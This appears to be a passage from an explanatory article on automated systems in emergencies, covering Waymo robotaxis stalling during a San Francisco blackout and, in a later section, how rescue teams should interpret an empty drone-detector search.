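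At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose far above normal, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and after over 96% of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

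KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that is the number of stops rather than cars. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times.

The waiting cars harmed people who had nothing to do with them. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Another car blocked a fire crew heading to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, including one 53-minute call that was mostly on hold. The agency acknowledges that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

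A calculation shows how such a backlog forms. If 70 agents serve 3,000 cars, each car asks for help after two hours of driving, and each answer takes a minute, about 25 agents are busy at any time. Now suppose 800 of the cars enter a blackout and ask after every five minutes of driving. The agents can answer only 4,200 requests an hour, so each car waits about nine minutes for an agent. With twice as many agents, the wait would fall to about half a minute. If the cars in the blackout instead asked after every 20 minutes of driving, the original 70 agents could keep up.

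Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which makes its cars more likely to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop without sending a request. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals surge. These changes are sensible for a power cut, but an earthquake could produce requests about rubble, damaged roads and evacuation routes, which a blackout label would not resolve. If the earthquake also disabled the mobile network, extra agents could not help.

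Smith adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrive could waste time on a car that cannot move until another does. He suggests that companies may also lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it could add agents as demand rose, but it did not say how many staff it had added for surges. It also did not commit to connecting its software to the fire department's "avoid the area" notices. California gave companies until July 1, 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. That should reduce the time dispatchers spend on hold, but the person who answers must also be able to get the car moved.

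No fixed preference for waiting or moving would have worked in both cases, because the Cruise car should have waited and many Waymo cars should have moved. A car that may have hit someone should stay still until a person has checked the scene. A car at a dark traffic signal, with no sign of a collision, should have a way to proceed or clear the intersection if nobody answers its request for help.

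### What to do after an empty search

If a rescue drone's detector reports nothing, the operator has to decide whether the flight counts as a search of that ground.

The operator should record the light, weather, flying height, ground cover, camera, software version and confidence threshold. If the team has measured recall in similar conditions, planners can use that figure to lower the probability that the person is there. Otherwise, planners should mark the ground "not effectively searched" on the shared map and leave the probability unchanged. A map that shows only where the drone flew would not distinguish a useless flight at dusk from a good one at noon.

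A quick check during the mission can expose a serious detector failure. Before the flight, the team places three dummies in dull clothing at recorded positions in similar terrain. If the detector misses all three, its recall is probably below 63%, and the planners should not use the daylight figure. If it finds all three, the team can be 95% confident only that recall is above 37%. The operator can also check whether the detector found search team members visible in the images.

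The stopping rule can help people decide which detections to examine. Checking a doubtful patch of an image takes seconds, and a missed person may die, so the threshold for review should be as low as the available reviewers can handle. Reviewers should also examine some images without detections, starting with those from places where the missing person is most likely to be.

The next step is to choose a search that is likely to succeed where the first one failed. Planners can compare the chance of finding the person per hour:

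p × r / t

Here p is the probability that the person is in the sector, r is the chance that the new search would find them there, and t is the search time in hours. Suppose p is still 0.4 after a dusk flight with an ordinary camera. A thermal drone would take half an hour and have a 50% chance of finding the person if they are there, while a ground team would take six hours and have an 80% chance. The value of p × r / t is 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 0.4 per hour, for the drone and about 0.05 for the ground team, so the drone should go first.

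If the drone finds nobody, p falls to 0.25, which is still high enough to justify sending people. The team should not wait for the drone's result if searchers are available, because the person may be getting colder. If warm rocks or dense trees would hide a person from the thermal camera, the drone's 50% estimate no longer applies, and it may be better to send ground searchers first.
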